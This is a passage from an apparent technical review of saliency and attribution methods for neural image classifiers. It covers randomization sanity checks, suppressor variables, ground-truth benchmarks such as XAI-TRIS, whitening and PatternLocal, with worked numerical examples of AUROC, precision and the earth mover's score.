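- They randomized the network's weights from the last layer downwards, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. The methods fell into the same two groups, and the converging ones gave similar maps even after some convolutional layers were random. Randomizing only the last layer of VGG-16 reversed the sign of a PatternAttribution map but otherwise left it much the same.
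- They replaced the scores at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, sent both back towards the input, and measured the cosine between the results. For all the modified backward passes except basic LRP and DeepLIFT, the cosine reached at least 0.99, although one LRP setting converged less strongly on VGG-16. PatternNet was among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution was slower, but still exponential.

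DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT also converged, which is good evidence for their explanation.

These results also cast doubt on what PatternAttribution's top result in the patch test shows. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a map that marks the object's edges and textures will select the right patches for removal whether or not it reflects how the last layers distinguish between classes. The same map can therefore do well in the patch test and poorly in the randomization test without either result being wrong.

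### Disputes over the randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the same conflict between tests. Guided BackProp and several variants of LRP did worse than the gradient in a test that randomizes the weights, but substantially better in one that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy and measures the effect on the output. Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to the randomization test.

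One reason is that noise alone can earn a good score. Two independent maps of random values have no covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero, and a method that returned such maps would pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success. The other reason is that a good map should stay partly the same after randomization. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake relevant. When Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the lake and the grass in their pictures stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps.

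This is a strong argument against ranking methods by their SSIM after randomization. It is weaker against a cosine of 0.99 between maps that started from unrelated vectors, because shared irrelevant regions would explain some similarity but hardly that much. It also doesn't explain why, in *When Explanations Lie*, the positive-only variant of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture with both animals. The network was unchanged in that example, and it must respond to both animals to tell them apart.

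*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes another mechanism, in which discarding negative terms makes the backward pass add up the weights of active neurons. This sum points towards the input image. In a network with one hidden layer and enough random weights that favor no direction, the backward pass returns approximately the image. This explains why randomizing the upper layers changes the result so little. The mechanism also applies to Guided BackProp, which does not multiply non-negative matrices.

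To separate the two accounts, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the later layers of VGG-16 instead of randomizing them. In the dense layers, they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs. The maps lost much of their content, so at least some changes to the later layers affect them. But deleting so many weights can create the zero columns and right angles that the rank-one theorem's assumptions exclude, so the result does not refute the theorem. Zheng and colleagues did not test PatternAttribution.

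A third dispute concerns Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory behind some forms of LRP and behind PatternAttribution. The theory explains a layer's output by comparing the input with a reference called a root point. As Kindermans and colleagues note, choosing a root point amounts to estimating the distractor. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the root point may depend on the layer's input, the theory can justify any map. As with the earlier requirement to reproduce the output, too many estimators qualify, and another criterion is needed to choose between them. Arras and colleagues (2022) had argued that the theory's maps do not suffer from the reported insensitivity. Sixt and Landgraf repeated that study and took it as another illustration of how hard it is to judge maps by experiment.

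### Pattern estimates tested against known directions

Later work on hidden layers adopted the pattern formula but not ρ. If the true direction is known, one can measure the angle between it and the estimate, which avoids ρ's dependence on the strength of the distractor.

The most direct test of this kind is the comparison by Pahde and colleagues, in which patterns came closer than weights to the direction of an inserted concept. They also checked whether the weights did badly only because the activations had different scales, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 on the skin photographs and the hand X-rays. Rescaling the activations did not affect the pattern. It brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

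The design somewhat favors patterns. If the images with and without the concept differ in nothing else, the pattern equals the average of the true directions by construction. The test therefore mainly shows how badly the weights perform, and how well patterns perform when the two groups of images differ in other ways.

Pahde and colleagues also showed that a wrong concept direction can lead to a false conclusion about a model. They built a two-feature classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves the features along (1, 1). The classifier's output does not depend on the concept, since 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. They then added a distractor and rotated it. The measured sensitivity to the concept stayed at zero at every angle when they used the pattern as the estimated concept direction. When they instead used the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept, the sensitivity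 became positive or negative depending on the distractor's angle, so a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the model relied on the concept.

These studies need examples labeled with the concept. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) try to do without labels by learning filters and patterns together. Their method groups the activations of image patches to find the filters and estimates a matching pattern for each. It recovered both the filters and the patterns on synthetic data built from known pairs. Those data were sums of signals and distractors, as the method assumes, so the test shows that it works when its assumptions hold. For trained networks, where they had no known pairs, they relied on other measures, such as how well each filter picked out the image regions that people had labeled with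 a concept.

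## Linear images with a planted pattern

An experimenter who decides which pixels of an image carry information can check a saliency map against that decision. Wilming and colleagues built such a test in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (*Machine Learning*, April 2022). They took the design Haufe and colleagues had used to simulate brain recordings, treated its 8 × 8 grid of channels as a small image, and ran more than a dozen saliency methods on it.

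### Building the images

Each image x is a list of 64 pixel values and the sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

The label y, which the classifier has to predict, is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The signal pattern a has a blob in the upper left corner, another of opposite sign in the lower left, and zeros elsewhere. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ varies randomly from image to image. The noise η is Gaussian with a random covariance matrix, so it is correlated across pixels, and almost any pixel can help cancel noise in an informative one. The correct answer is the set of pixels where a is not zero, and any importance assigned to the right half of the image is a false positive.

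Wilming and colleagues first scaled the three parts to the same overall size, so the λs, which add up to 1, set their proportions. They tried five signal strengths, with λ₁ at 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and split the remainder equally between distractor and noise. Even at λ₁ = 0.08, the other two parts have 0.46 each, so the signal makes up only about 1.5% of the total variance. A classifier can still label nearly all the images correctly at that strength, because it can use some pixels to cancel the distractor and noise in others. With λ₁ = 0, the images contain no information about the label, and accuracy on new images was 50%, as expected.

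For each strength they generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. The classifier was logistic regression, implemented both with the scikit-learn library and as a single-layer neural network. Methods such as LRP and PatternNet need the network version. The two versions should learn the same weights, but in practice their weights differed slightly.

### AUROC and precision at 90% specificity

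Both of the paper's main scores start from the absolute values of a map. Suppose six pixels in a row have importance 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first two are informative.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, choose a threshold, mark every pixel at or above it, and note the share of informative pixels and the share of uninformative pixels that this marks. Then lower the threshold step by step:

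| Threshold | Informative pixels marked | Uninformative pixels marked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

With the uninformative share on the horizontal axis, the curve has height 1/2 over the first quarter and height 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1 = 7/8. Comparing pixels in pairs gives the same number. Of the 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of an informative and an uninformative pixel, the informative pixel has the higher importance in seven. In the eighth, the informative pixel has importance 0.3 and the uninformative one has 0.8. A random map has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

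Precision at 90% specificity depends only on the highest values in the map. Specificity is the share of uninformative pixels that stay unmarked, and precision is the share of marked pixels that are informative. In the six-pixel row, marking even one uninformative pixel would lower the specificity to 75%, so the threshold has to stay above 0.8. Only the first pixel is then marked, and it is informative, so the precision is 1.0.

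The marked set omits the second informative pixel, but this does not reduce the precision. Wilming and colleagues designed the metric this way because a model may use only some of the informative pixels. If two pixels carry the same signal, a classifier can rely on one and ignore the other, and a map that leaves the ignored pixel blank would describe the classifier correctly. If the second pixel's importance fell from 0.3 to 0, the AUROC would drop to 4/8, no better than chance, while the precision would stay at 1.0.

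On larger images, whether missed pixels lower the precision depends on how it is calculated. Suppose that 8 of 64 pixels are informative. A specificity of 90% then allows five false positives among the other 56 pixels, and Wilming and colleagues use the lowest threshold that meets this limit. Applied literally, this rule gives a perfect ranking a precision of 8/(8 + 5) = 0.62. A map that ranks four informative pixels first and the other four last gets 4/(4 + 5) = 0.44, so the missed pixels do lower its score. But scikit-learn's function for these curves skips thresholds that only add pixels of one kind by default, which gives both maps a score of 1. Anyone comparing precision values between studies should check which calculation the researchers used.

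### Which methods found the pattern

At the highest signal strength, four methods came close to the best possible scores, and several popular ones did only a little better than chance.

| Method | What it computes for a linear model | Result at high signal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern | covariance of each pixel with the output | near the top |
| FIRM | the same covariance, divided by the pixel's standard deviation | near the top |
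| PatternNet | the pattern, estimated through the network | near the top |
| PatternAttribution | pattern times weight | near the top |
| SHAP | average contribution over sets of other pixels | intermediate |
| LRP, deep Taylor decomposition | shares of the output, passed back to the pixels | intermediate |
| LIME | approximately the weights | AUROC near 0.6 |
| Permutation methods | loss of performance when a pixel's values are shuffled | AUROC near 0.6 |

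The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) shows how much the model's average output changes with one pixel when the other pixels vary with it as they normally do. The formula in the table holds for a linear model and Gaussian data.

LIME did badly because a linear approximation to a linear model is the model itself, including its weights on suppressor variables. The permutation methods have a related problem. In the example of the two microphones, x₁ = y + e, x₂ = e and the output is x₁ − x₂. Shuffling x₂ across inputs replaces e with an unrelated hum e′, so the output becomes y + e − e′ and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x₁ raises it to 4, so the microphone that records only hum gets half as much importance as the one that records the voice.

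SHAP did better, probably because Wilming and colleagues chose a version that allows for correlations between features. On the input (3, 2), the version that treats features as independent gives the two microphones 3 and −2. The correlated version starts from what each feature reveals about the output. If we know only that x₁ = 3, the best linear guess is 1.5. If we know only x₂, the best guess is 0, because x₂ is unrelated to the voice. With both, the output is 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives

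x₁: (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25

x₂: (0 + (1 − 1.5))/2 = −0.25

Most of the false importance is gone, but some of it survives.

Wilming and colleagues point out that the best-performing maps barely resemble the individual images they are supposed to explain. For a linear model, PatternNet and PatternAttribution return the same picture for every input, apart from its scale and sign. This is not a disadvantage in this benchmark, because the informative pixels are always in the same place and nearly everything visible in a single image is distractor or noise. Such a map would be of little use to a radiologist who wants to know what is wrong with a particular patient.

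### The same failures in the optimal classifier

One might suspect that the false positives come from training on only 800 images. The later paper *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* removes that suspicion by analyzing the best possible classifier for a two-feature problem. The first feature is x₁ = y + h₁ and the second is x₂ = h₂, where y is again −1 or 1. The noise terms h₁ and h₂ are Gaussian with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. As Haufe and colleagues set out in their 2026 article, the optimal weights satisfy

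w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂.

In the paper's example, the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. The ratio is then −1.01, so the uninformative feature gets slightly more weight than the informative one. If s₂ shrinks while the correlation stays the same, the ratio's magnitude grows without limit. More data and better training would not help, because these are the weights that good training should find.

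The pattern's entry for x₂ is its covariance with the output:

w₁ · c·s₁·s₂ + w₂ · s₂² = w₁ · c·s₁·s₂ − w₁ · c·s₁·s₂ = 0

This holds for every correlation and noise level, so FIRM's score for x₂ is also zero. Gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all give x₂ a non-zero score whenever c is not zero. So do partial dependence plots, which chart the average output against one feature, and counterfactual explanations, which search for a small input change that would alter the prediction.

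Whether Shapley values give importance to a suppressor depends on the version. In the two-feature analysis, one version gives it none, but Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that this is true only for that example and a particular approximation. The −0.25 above shows that a version that accounts for correlations can still give importance to a suppressor.

### Is the benchmark circular?

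The benchmark defines importance as association with the label. The linear pattern and FIRM estimate each pixel's association with the classifier's output, which follows the label closely when the classifier is good. FIRM's score is the ordinary correlation coefficient between pixel and output, multiplied by a constant. It is therefore unsurprising that these methods perform best. Wilming and colleagues say that, for data of this kind, each pixel's covariance with the label is enough to find the informative pixels. A function that doesn't use the model at all could therefore get a top score as an explanation of it.

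The benchmark can give a perfect score to an explanation that assigns importance to a feature the model ignores. Suppose three microphones record independent noise, and the first two also record the same voice. Voice and noise all have variance one. If a model outputs only the first microphone's signal, its weights are (1, 0, 0). The covariances of the three features with the output are 2, 1 and 0, and dividing by the output's variance, 2, gives the pattern (1, 1/2, 0). The second microphone gets half as much importance as the first, although removing it would not change the model's output. The pattern's AUROC is still 1, because the second microphone carries the voice.

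PatternAttribution multiplies the pattern by the weights and returns (1, 0, 0), which is a better account of this model. Its AUROC is only 0.75 because the second and third microphones tie, so AUROC ranks it below the map that is wrong about the model. Precision at 90% specificity, which Wilming and colleagues added with this kind of case in mind, is 1 for both maps.

They reply to the charge of circularity that they propose only a necessary condition. A feature must have a statistical association with the target to count as important, but the association alone is not enough. Haufe and colleagues repeat this in the 2026 article, and *GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark for text classifiers, calls the same rule a "minimal requirement" and says that it aims for explanations that are true to the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* states the rule more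 cautiously, as a requirement for interpretations that rely on statistical relevance. Haufe and colleagues also argue that LIME is circular too, because its creators never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance.

The reply defends the low scores well. A map that gives high importance to pixels unrelated to the label will mislead a reader who uses it to locate disease, however the benchmark defines importance. The reply defends the high scores much less well, because a necessary condition can rule methods out but cannot rank the ones that remain. Even a map that marks nothing would meet the condition. AUROC also goes beyond the condition, because it lowers a map's score for leaving out informative pixels, as if every associated pixel had to be important. The precision score is closer to what the authors say they are testing.

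It is also doubtful that the condition is always necessary. Martin and Haufe object that some information exists only in combinations of features. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1 at random, and let y = x₁x₂. Given either feature alone, y is equally likely to be −1 or 1, but the two together determine it. (The paper prints the example with values of 0 and 1, for which each feature alone does carry some information.) A rule that requires each feature to be associated with the target on its own would reject both features, so a correct map would fail it. The linear benchmark cannot reveal this weakness, because its pixels contribute to the label only through sums. The objection carries some weight because Haufe helped introduce both the pattern and the benchmark.

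Martin and Haufe's own proposal tries to keep combinations without letting suppressors back in. They illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a test for diabetes. The measured blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. About 15% of patients have diabetes. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 21% after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate and well under 0.1% after one with 110 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the reading by itself. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrate a negative score, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

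Their modified version, cc-Shapley, measures what a feature adds when someone sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Once an experimenter has fixed the glucose level, it gives no information about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrate gets a score of zero. In the product example, x₁ still determines y when x₂ is fixed at −1, so both features keep their importance. The method requires knowing which variables cause which. A doctor can draw a diagram of these causes for blood glucose, but nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph.

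### Lesions on noise and on brain scans

An earlier test with known answers used a deep network and gave a very different ranking. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, inserted artificial lesions into images of 140 × 192 pixels. One class of images had no lesions, and the other had two round ones, 10 pixels across, at random places in the upper half of the brain area. The background was either a slice from a real MRI scan or Perlin noise, an artificial cloudy texture, and the lesions were identical for both. A convolutional network similar to VGG, trained on 42,000 images, distinguished the classes with an average accuracy of 98% on the noise and 94% on the scans.

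Budding and colleagues scored the maps of 200 images with lesions. Almost every method got a high AUROC, even those whose maps looked poor, because the two lesions cover only about 160 of 26,880 pixels. If a map ranks 5% of the background above every lesion pixel and the rest below, its AUROC is 0.95, yet when the threshold is low enough to include the lesions, about nine in ten marked pixels are background. The researchers therefore put more trust in two scores that focus on the highest-ranked pixels, precision at 99% specificity and mean average precision, which averages precision over many thresholds.

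The gradient scored relatively well on both backgrounds, although in a linear model it is only the weight vector. The basic rule of LRP did well on the scans but less well on the noise, and PatternNet did better on the noise than on the scans. Guided BackProp, DeConvNet (a related method) and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. The gradient, basic LRP and PatternAttribution also marked lesions in images that had none, mainly on the scans. These false lesions did not affect the scores, which can only be computed on images with both lesion and background pixels.

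The network, the images and the way the signal enters them all differ from the linear benchmark, and any of these differences could explain the change in ranking. One difference is directly relevant to the dispute over circularity. The lesions move from image to image, so every pixel where a lesion can fall has some association with the label, and the whole region is informative by the linear benchmark's definition. Budding and colleagues instead count only the lesions present in each image. A map of each pixel's covariance with the label, which easily scores best on the linear benchmark, would highlight the whole region here without locating any individual lesion.

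## Non-linear images with planted shapes

A linear classifier cannot reliably detect a shape that moves around the image, and most problems people give to neural networks are non-linear in this way or another. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023; published in *Machine Learning*, 2024) is a benchmark with three kinds of non-linearity and a linear task for comparison. Each data set has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. The signal is a tetromino, a Tetris shape made of four square blocks, and comes in two forms, a T and an L.

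### Four tasks and three backgrounds

In three of the four tasks, the shapes have fixed positions, with the T near the top left corner and the L near the bottom right. Let a be an image of the shape, η the background and α the signal strength.

- **Linear:** each image contains either a T or an L, added to the background, so x = αa + (1 − α)η. The classifier has to tell which.
- **Multiplicative:** the shape dims the background, so x = (1 − αa)η, multiplied pixel by pixel. On a noise background, a pixel's average is zero with or without the shape, and only its spread changes. Its covariance with the label is therefore zero.
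- **Moved and rotated:** a thinner T or L appears at a random place, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The label depends on whether the two signs match, so one shape alone gives no information about it.

Logistic regression did no better than chance on the last three tasks, so Clark and colleagues used it only on the linear one. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all four.

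Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the same noise after blurring, and gray-scale photographs from ImageNet. Blurring creates suppressor variables. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the noise around it, so neighboring pixels average mostly the same noise values. With the blur used here, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, two background pixels at distance d have a correlation of exp(−d²/400), ignoring the borders, which is 0.94 at 5 pixels. A pixel 5 pixels outside the T contains no signal, but it explains 88% of the variance of the background at the T's edge. A classifier can subtract that pixel's value to reduce the background noise at the edge, just as the weights in the two-microphone example subtract the hum.

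The accuracies suggest that the models do this. Logistic regression classified 89.7% of the linear images correctly on white noise with α = 0.03, and 100.0% on blurred noise with a weaker signal, α = 0.02. In the multiplicative task, the convolutional network needed α = 0.64 on white noise but reached 98.5% accuracy with α = 0.04 on blurred noise, because neighboring pixels reveal how bright a dimmed pixel should have been.

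### Three scores for a map

The correct set is the pixels that the shapes cover. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes the positions of both shapes, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. Clark and colleagues compare the absolute values of a map with this set in three ways. The six-pixel map used earlier to explain AUROC can illustrate all three. Its importance values are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first two pixels are informative.

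Top-k precision is the fraction of the k highest-ranked pixels that are informative, where k is the total number of informative pixels. Here k is 2, and the top two pixels are the first and the third. Only one of them is informative, so the precision is 0.5.

The earth mover's distance treats the map as piles of earth and asks how much work it would take to turn them into the correct map. Both maps are first scaled to a total of 1. The six piles become 0.375, 0.125, 0.333, 0.083, 0.042 and 0.042, and the target is 0.5 on each of the first two pixels. In a single row, the work is the sum of the amounts that have to cross each boundary between neighbors:

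0.125 + 0.5 + 0.167 + 0.083 + 0.042 = 0.917

The score divides this by the largest distance between two pixels, 5, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.82.

Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls on informative pixels, here (0.9 + 0.3)/2.4 = 0.5.

The table also includes four simple maps for comparison. For precision, ties are broken at random and the results are averaged.

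| Map | Top-k precision | Earth mover's score | Importance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six-pixel map | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Pixel 1 only (informative) | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Pixel 3 only (uninformative) | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pixel 6 only (uninformative) | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |

A uniform map gets 0.60 on the earth mover's score. A map that puts all its importance on uninformative pixels can score higher if those pixels are next to the informative ones. This is a weakness in a benchmark about suppressors, because the most useful suppressor pixels are close to the shape. Importance mass accuracy gives no credit for nearby pixels, and it doesn't penalize a map for leaving out informative pixels, which a model may not be using.

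However, its chance level varies by task. Two full-size shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, so a uniform map would get 0.125 when the positions are fixed. The thinner moving shape covers only 64 pixels, so the same map would get 0.016. Clark and colleagues soften the edges, which widens the shapes slightly and raises both scores. Because the chance level varies, they also scored four baselines that don't depend on the model: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random values, and the image itself.

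### Results by task

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods, including the gradient, Guided BackProp, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and several versions of SHAP. They scored the maps only on images the models had classified correctly. Clark and colleagues named no best method because the results varied so much between tasks and architectures.

Blurred backgrounds usually gave lower scores than white noise, most clearly in the importance mass accuracy for moved shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. But their comparison also changes the signal strength, because they tuned α separately for each background, and a fainter shape might be harder to mark. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* avoids this problem by keeping α at 0.2 in the XOR task while gradually replacing the white noise with blurred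 noise. The maps of all the existing methods tested got worse, which supports the suppressor explanation.

The Laplace filter beat nearly all the saliency methods on blurred backgrounds when the shapes moved or the task was XOR. It takes the difference between each pixel and its neighbors, which cancels a smooth background and leaves the edges of the shape, so it needs no model to find the shape. Clark and colleagues warn that the moved shapes are also unusually conspicuous, because the networks could not learn the task until the signal was made stronger.

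PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task, as in the earlier benchmark, and were the best methods on XOR. PatternNet can find the shapes in XOR even though no pixel covaries with the label, because it computes a pattern for each hidden neuron. A neuron that fires when both shapes are positive covaries with the pixels of both, so the map shows both shapes, which is the correct answer in this task. When the shapes move, a pattern averages over all the places where they can be, and both methods did worse. The XOR result covers only the fully connected network, because the convolutional networks did not train reliably in the software that these methods required.

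Two models with similar accuracy could have very different maps. On images of moved shapes over blurred noise, the fully connected network classified 99.5% correctly and the convolutional network 100.0%, but the convolutional network's maps scored much higher. The fully connected network's maps may still be accurate about that network, since it may rely on more of the background.

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) again found that the best method depends on whether the shape has a fixed position. The study used a smaller version of the benchmark, with 8 × 8-pixel images, and a convolutional network with 234 parameters. One of its new methods averages the squared gradient over all the training images and returns that average as the map for every input. The table shows importance mass accuracy on white noise.

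| Task | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Averaged squared gradient | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Multiplicative | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Moved and rotated | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The averaged map was the best of the four on the multiplicative task but close to random when the shapes moved. Integrated Gradients did well when the shapes moved but failed on the multiplicative task. It probably failed partly because it multiplies by the pixel's value, and the shape's pixels in that task have values close to zero.

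Katakam's other results are less useful. The networks trained on correlated backgrounds had an accuracy of about 50%, so we can't learn anything about suppressors from their maps. The task is learnable, since Clark and colleagues had trained convolutional networks to at least 86% accuracy on their small images with blurred backgrounds. Some XOR scores are negative, which is impossible for a share of non-negative importance. The correct map may have kept the negative signs of the subtracted shapes.

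### Removing the correlations first

If correlated pixels cause the false positives, removing the correlations before training the model might reduce them. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried this on the 8 × 8 images in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. Whitening replaces the features with linear combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have variance one. They tested four whitening transforms and a related technique, partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part of it that the other pixels cannot predict. They trained new models on the transformed images and scored the same sixteen methods.

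Averaged over methods and tasks, three of the transforms raised scores on blurred backgrounds nearly to those on white-noise backgrounds. All three treat the pixels symmetrically and keep each new feature close to an original pixel. Partial regression and the fourth transform, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped less. The gains varied across methods.

In theory the order was the opposite. For the two-feature problem with one suppressor, partial regression was the only technique that reduced the optimal weight on the suppressor to zero. The two microphones, x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, show why. The symmetric transform gives

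z₁ = (2y + e)/√5 and z₂ = (2e − y)/√5,

and the voice is y = (2z₁ − z₂)/√5. The second feature now has half the weight of the first, where the two original weights were equal in size. It is also no longer a suppressor, since some of the voice has leaked into it. But its correlation with the second microphone is still 0.89, and anyone who displays its weight at that microphone's position will place part of the voice there. Partial regression subtracts from x₁ everything that x₂ can predict, which leaves exactly y, so the second feature needs no weight.

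Clark and colleagues point out that partial regression loses this advantage with more features. They conclude that whitening does not protect against suppressors in every case. When there are more underlying sources than features, the whitened features inevitably mix signal with noise.

### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, the method from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that computes a new pattern around every input, leaves the model and its inputs alone and corrects the map. It applies a local linear surrogate with weights w to the training images, which gives an output ỹ = w·x for each. It then looks for the vector a that best reconstructs the images from these outputs, by minimizing

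E[Π(x)·|x − aỹ|²] + λ|a|²,

where the weight Π(x) falls with an image's distance from the input. For centered data, the solution is the weighted-covariance formula given earlier, with λ as its stabilizing constant. If there are too many pixels, the method first describes each image with fewer features, such as superpixels, which are patches of neighboring pixels.

Numbers show what this does in the paper's three-feature example, where x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The model can compute s₁s₂, whose sign is the label, as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Take an input with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, which gives x = (3, 0, 1). The gradient of the product is

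(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (1, 2, 1),

so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. If s₁, s₂ and d all have variance one, the covariances of the three features with ỹ are

x₁: 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1

x₂: −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2

x₃: 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 0

The map is proportional to (1, 2, 0), so the suppressor, x₃, has a score of zero. In a simulation with 2,500 points, PatternLocal's average score for x₃ was also close to zero, while the gradient, LIME and a version of SHAP gave it substantial importance.

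This calculation, like the paper's, uses the covariances of the whole data set. If Π is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 around the input, the covariances change and the map becomes proportional to (7, 11, 2). As the neighborhood shrinks further, the weighted features become uncorrelated and equally variable, and the map approaches the gradient, (1, 2, 1). The width of the neighborhood therefore controls how much of the suppressor remains. With a wide neighborhood, the map is still specific to the input because the weights w are, but it can mix in training images where the signal is elsewhere.

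The PatternLocal evaluation used the linear, XOR and moved-shape tasks from XAI-TRIS, with white and blurred noise. PatternLocal did clearly better than the other methods on XOR and on moved shapes over white noise. For moved shapes over blurred noise, it beat the other saliency methods, but the Sobel and Laplace filters matched or beat it. PatternLocal's scores stayed stable as blurred noise replaced white noise in the XOR experiment described above. The comparison did not include PatternNet or PatternAttribution, the previous leaders on XOR.

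PatternLocal's scores also depend on tuning that a user could not repeat on real data, which come without correct maps. For each data set and signal strength, a search over 200 trials picked the settings whose maps had the smallest earth mover's distance to the correct maps of the validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, including the width of the neighborhood, and the example above shows how much the width can matter. LIME had one setting, and the gradient, Guided BackProp and the edge filters had none. PatternLocal's scores are best read as what it can achieve with good settings.

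### Artificial lesions on brain scans

The second test of PatternLocal used more realistic images. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added artificial lesions to brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults. Unlike in the lesion test by Budding and colleagues, every image has lesions (three to five), and the class depends on their shape. To make the lesions, the researchers blurred random noise, turned it into black-and-white blobs, and sorted the blobs by compactness, which is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter and equals 1 for a circle. Regular lesions have a compactness above 0.8, and irregular ones below 0.4.

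Oliveira and colleagues scored saliency maps of VGG-16 with top-k precision, using the edge filters and an untrained network as baselines. Scores differed greatly between saliency methods applied to the same network. They also differed greatly between networks with different training histories, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Networks first trained on ImageNet photographs classified the lesions more accurately than networks first trained on brain scans, but their maps seemed to contain more of the brain's own structure, especially with Guided BackProp.

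For PatternLocal, the researchers reduced the scans to 128 × 128 pixels, used 2,500 for training and divided each scan into superpixels. They scored the maps twice, once in full and once with only the importance values above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. The table converts the maps' errors into scores so that higher is better.

| Method | Earth mover's score, full map | Mass accuracy, full map | Earth mover's score, above 0.9 | Mass accuracy, above 0.9 |
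|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Laplace filter | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Sobel filter | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Every method except LIME, even the edge filters, scored better than PatternLocal on full maps. With the cutoff, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's score, but Integrated Gradients still placed a much larger share of its importance on the lesions, though that share varied greatly between images. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. The researchers argue that the cutoff is more realistic because people look only at the most important regions, and that full maps penalize superpixels for many small scores. Superpixels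 also limit precision, since a lesion rarely fills one exactly.

The scans may also be a weaker test of suppressors than they seem. Oliveira and colleagues multiply the lesions into the scan, so the tissue underneath still affects a lesion's brightness, and a model can use the surrounding tissue to correct for that effect. The formula in the PatternLocal paper instead replaces the tissue inside a lesion with a constant gray, which would leave no background in the lesion to cancel.

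PatternLocal needs training images that are aligned with the image it is explaining. Brain scans are mostly aligned because scanners produce standard views, but ordinary photographs are not.

### A shared platform

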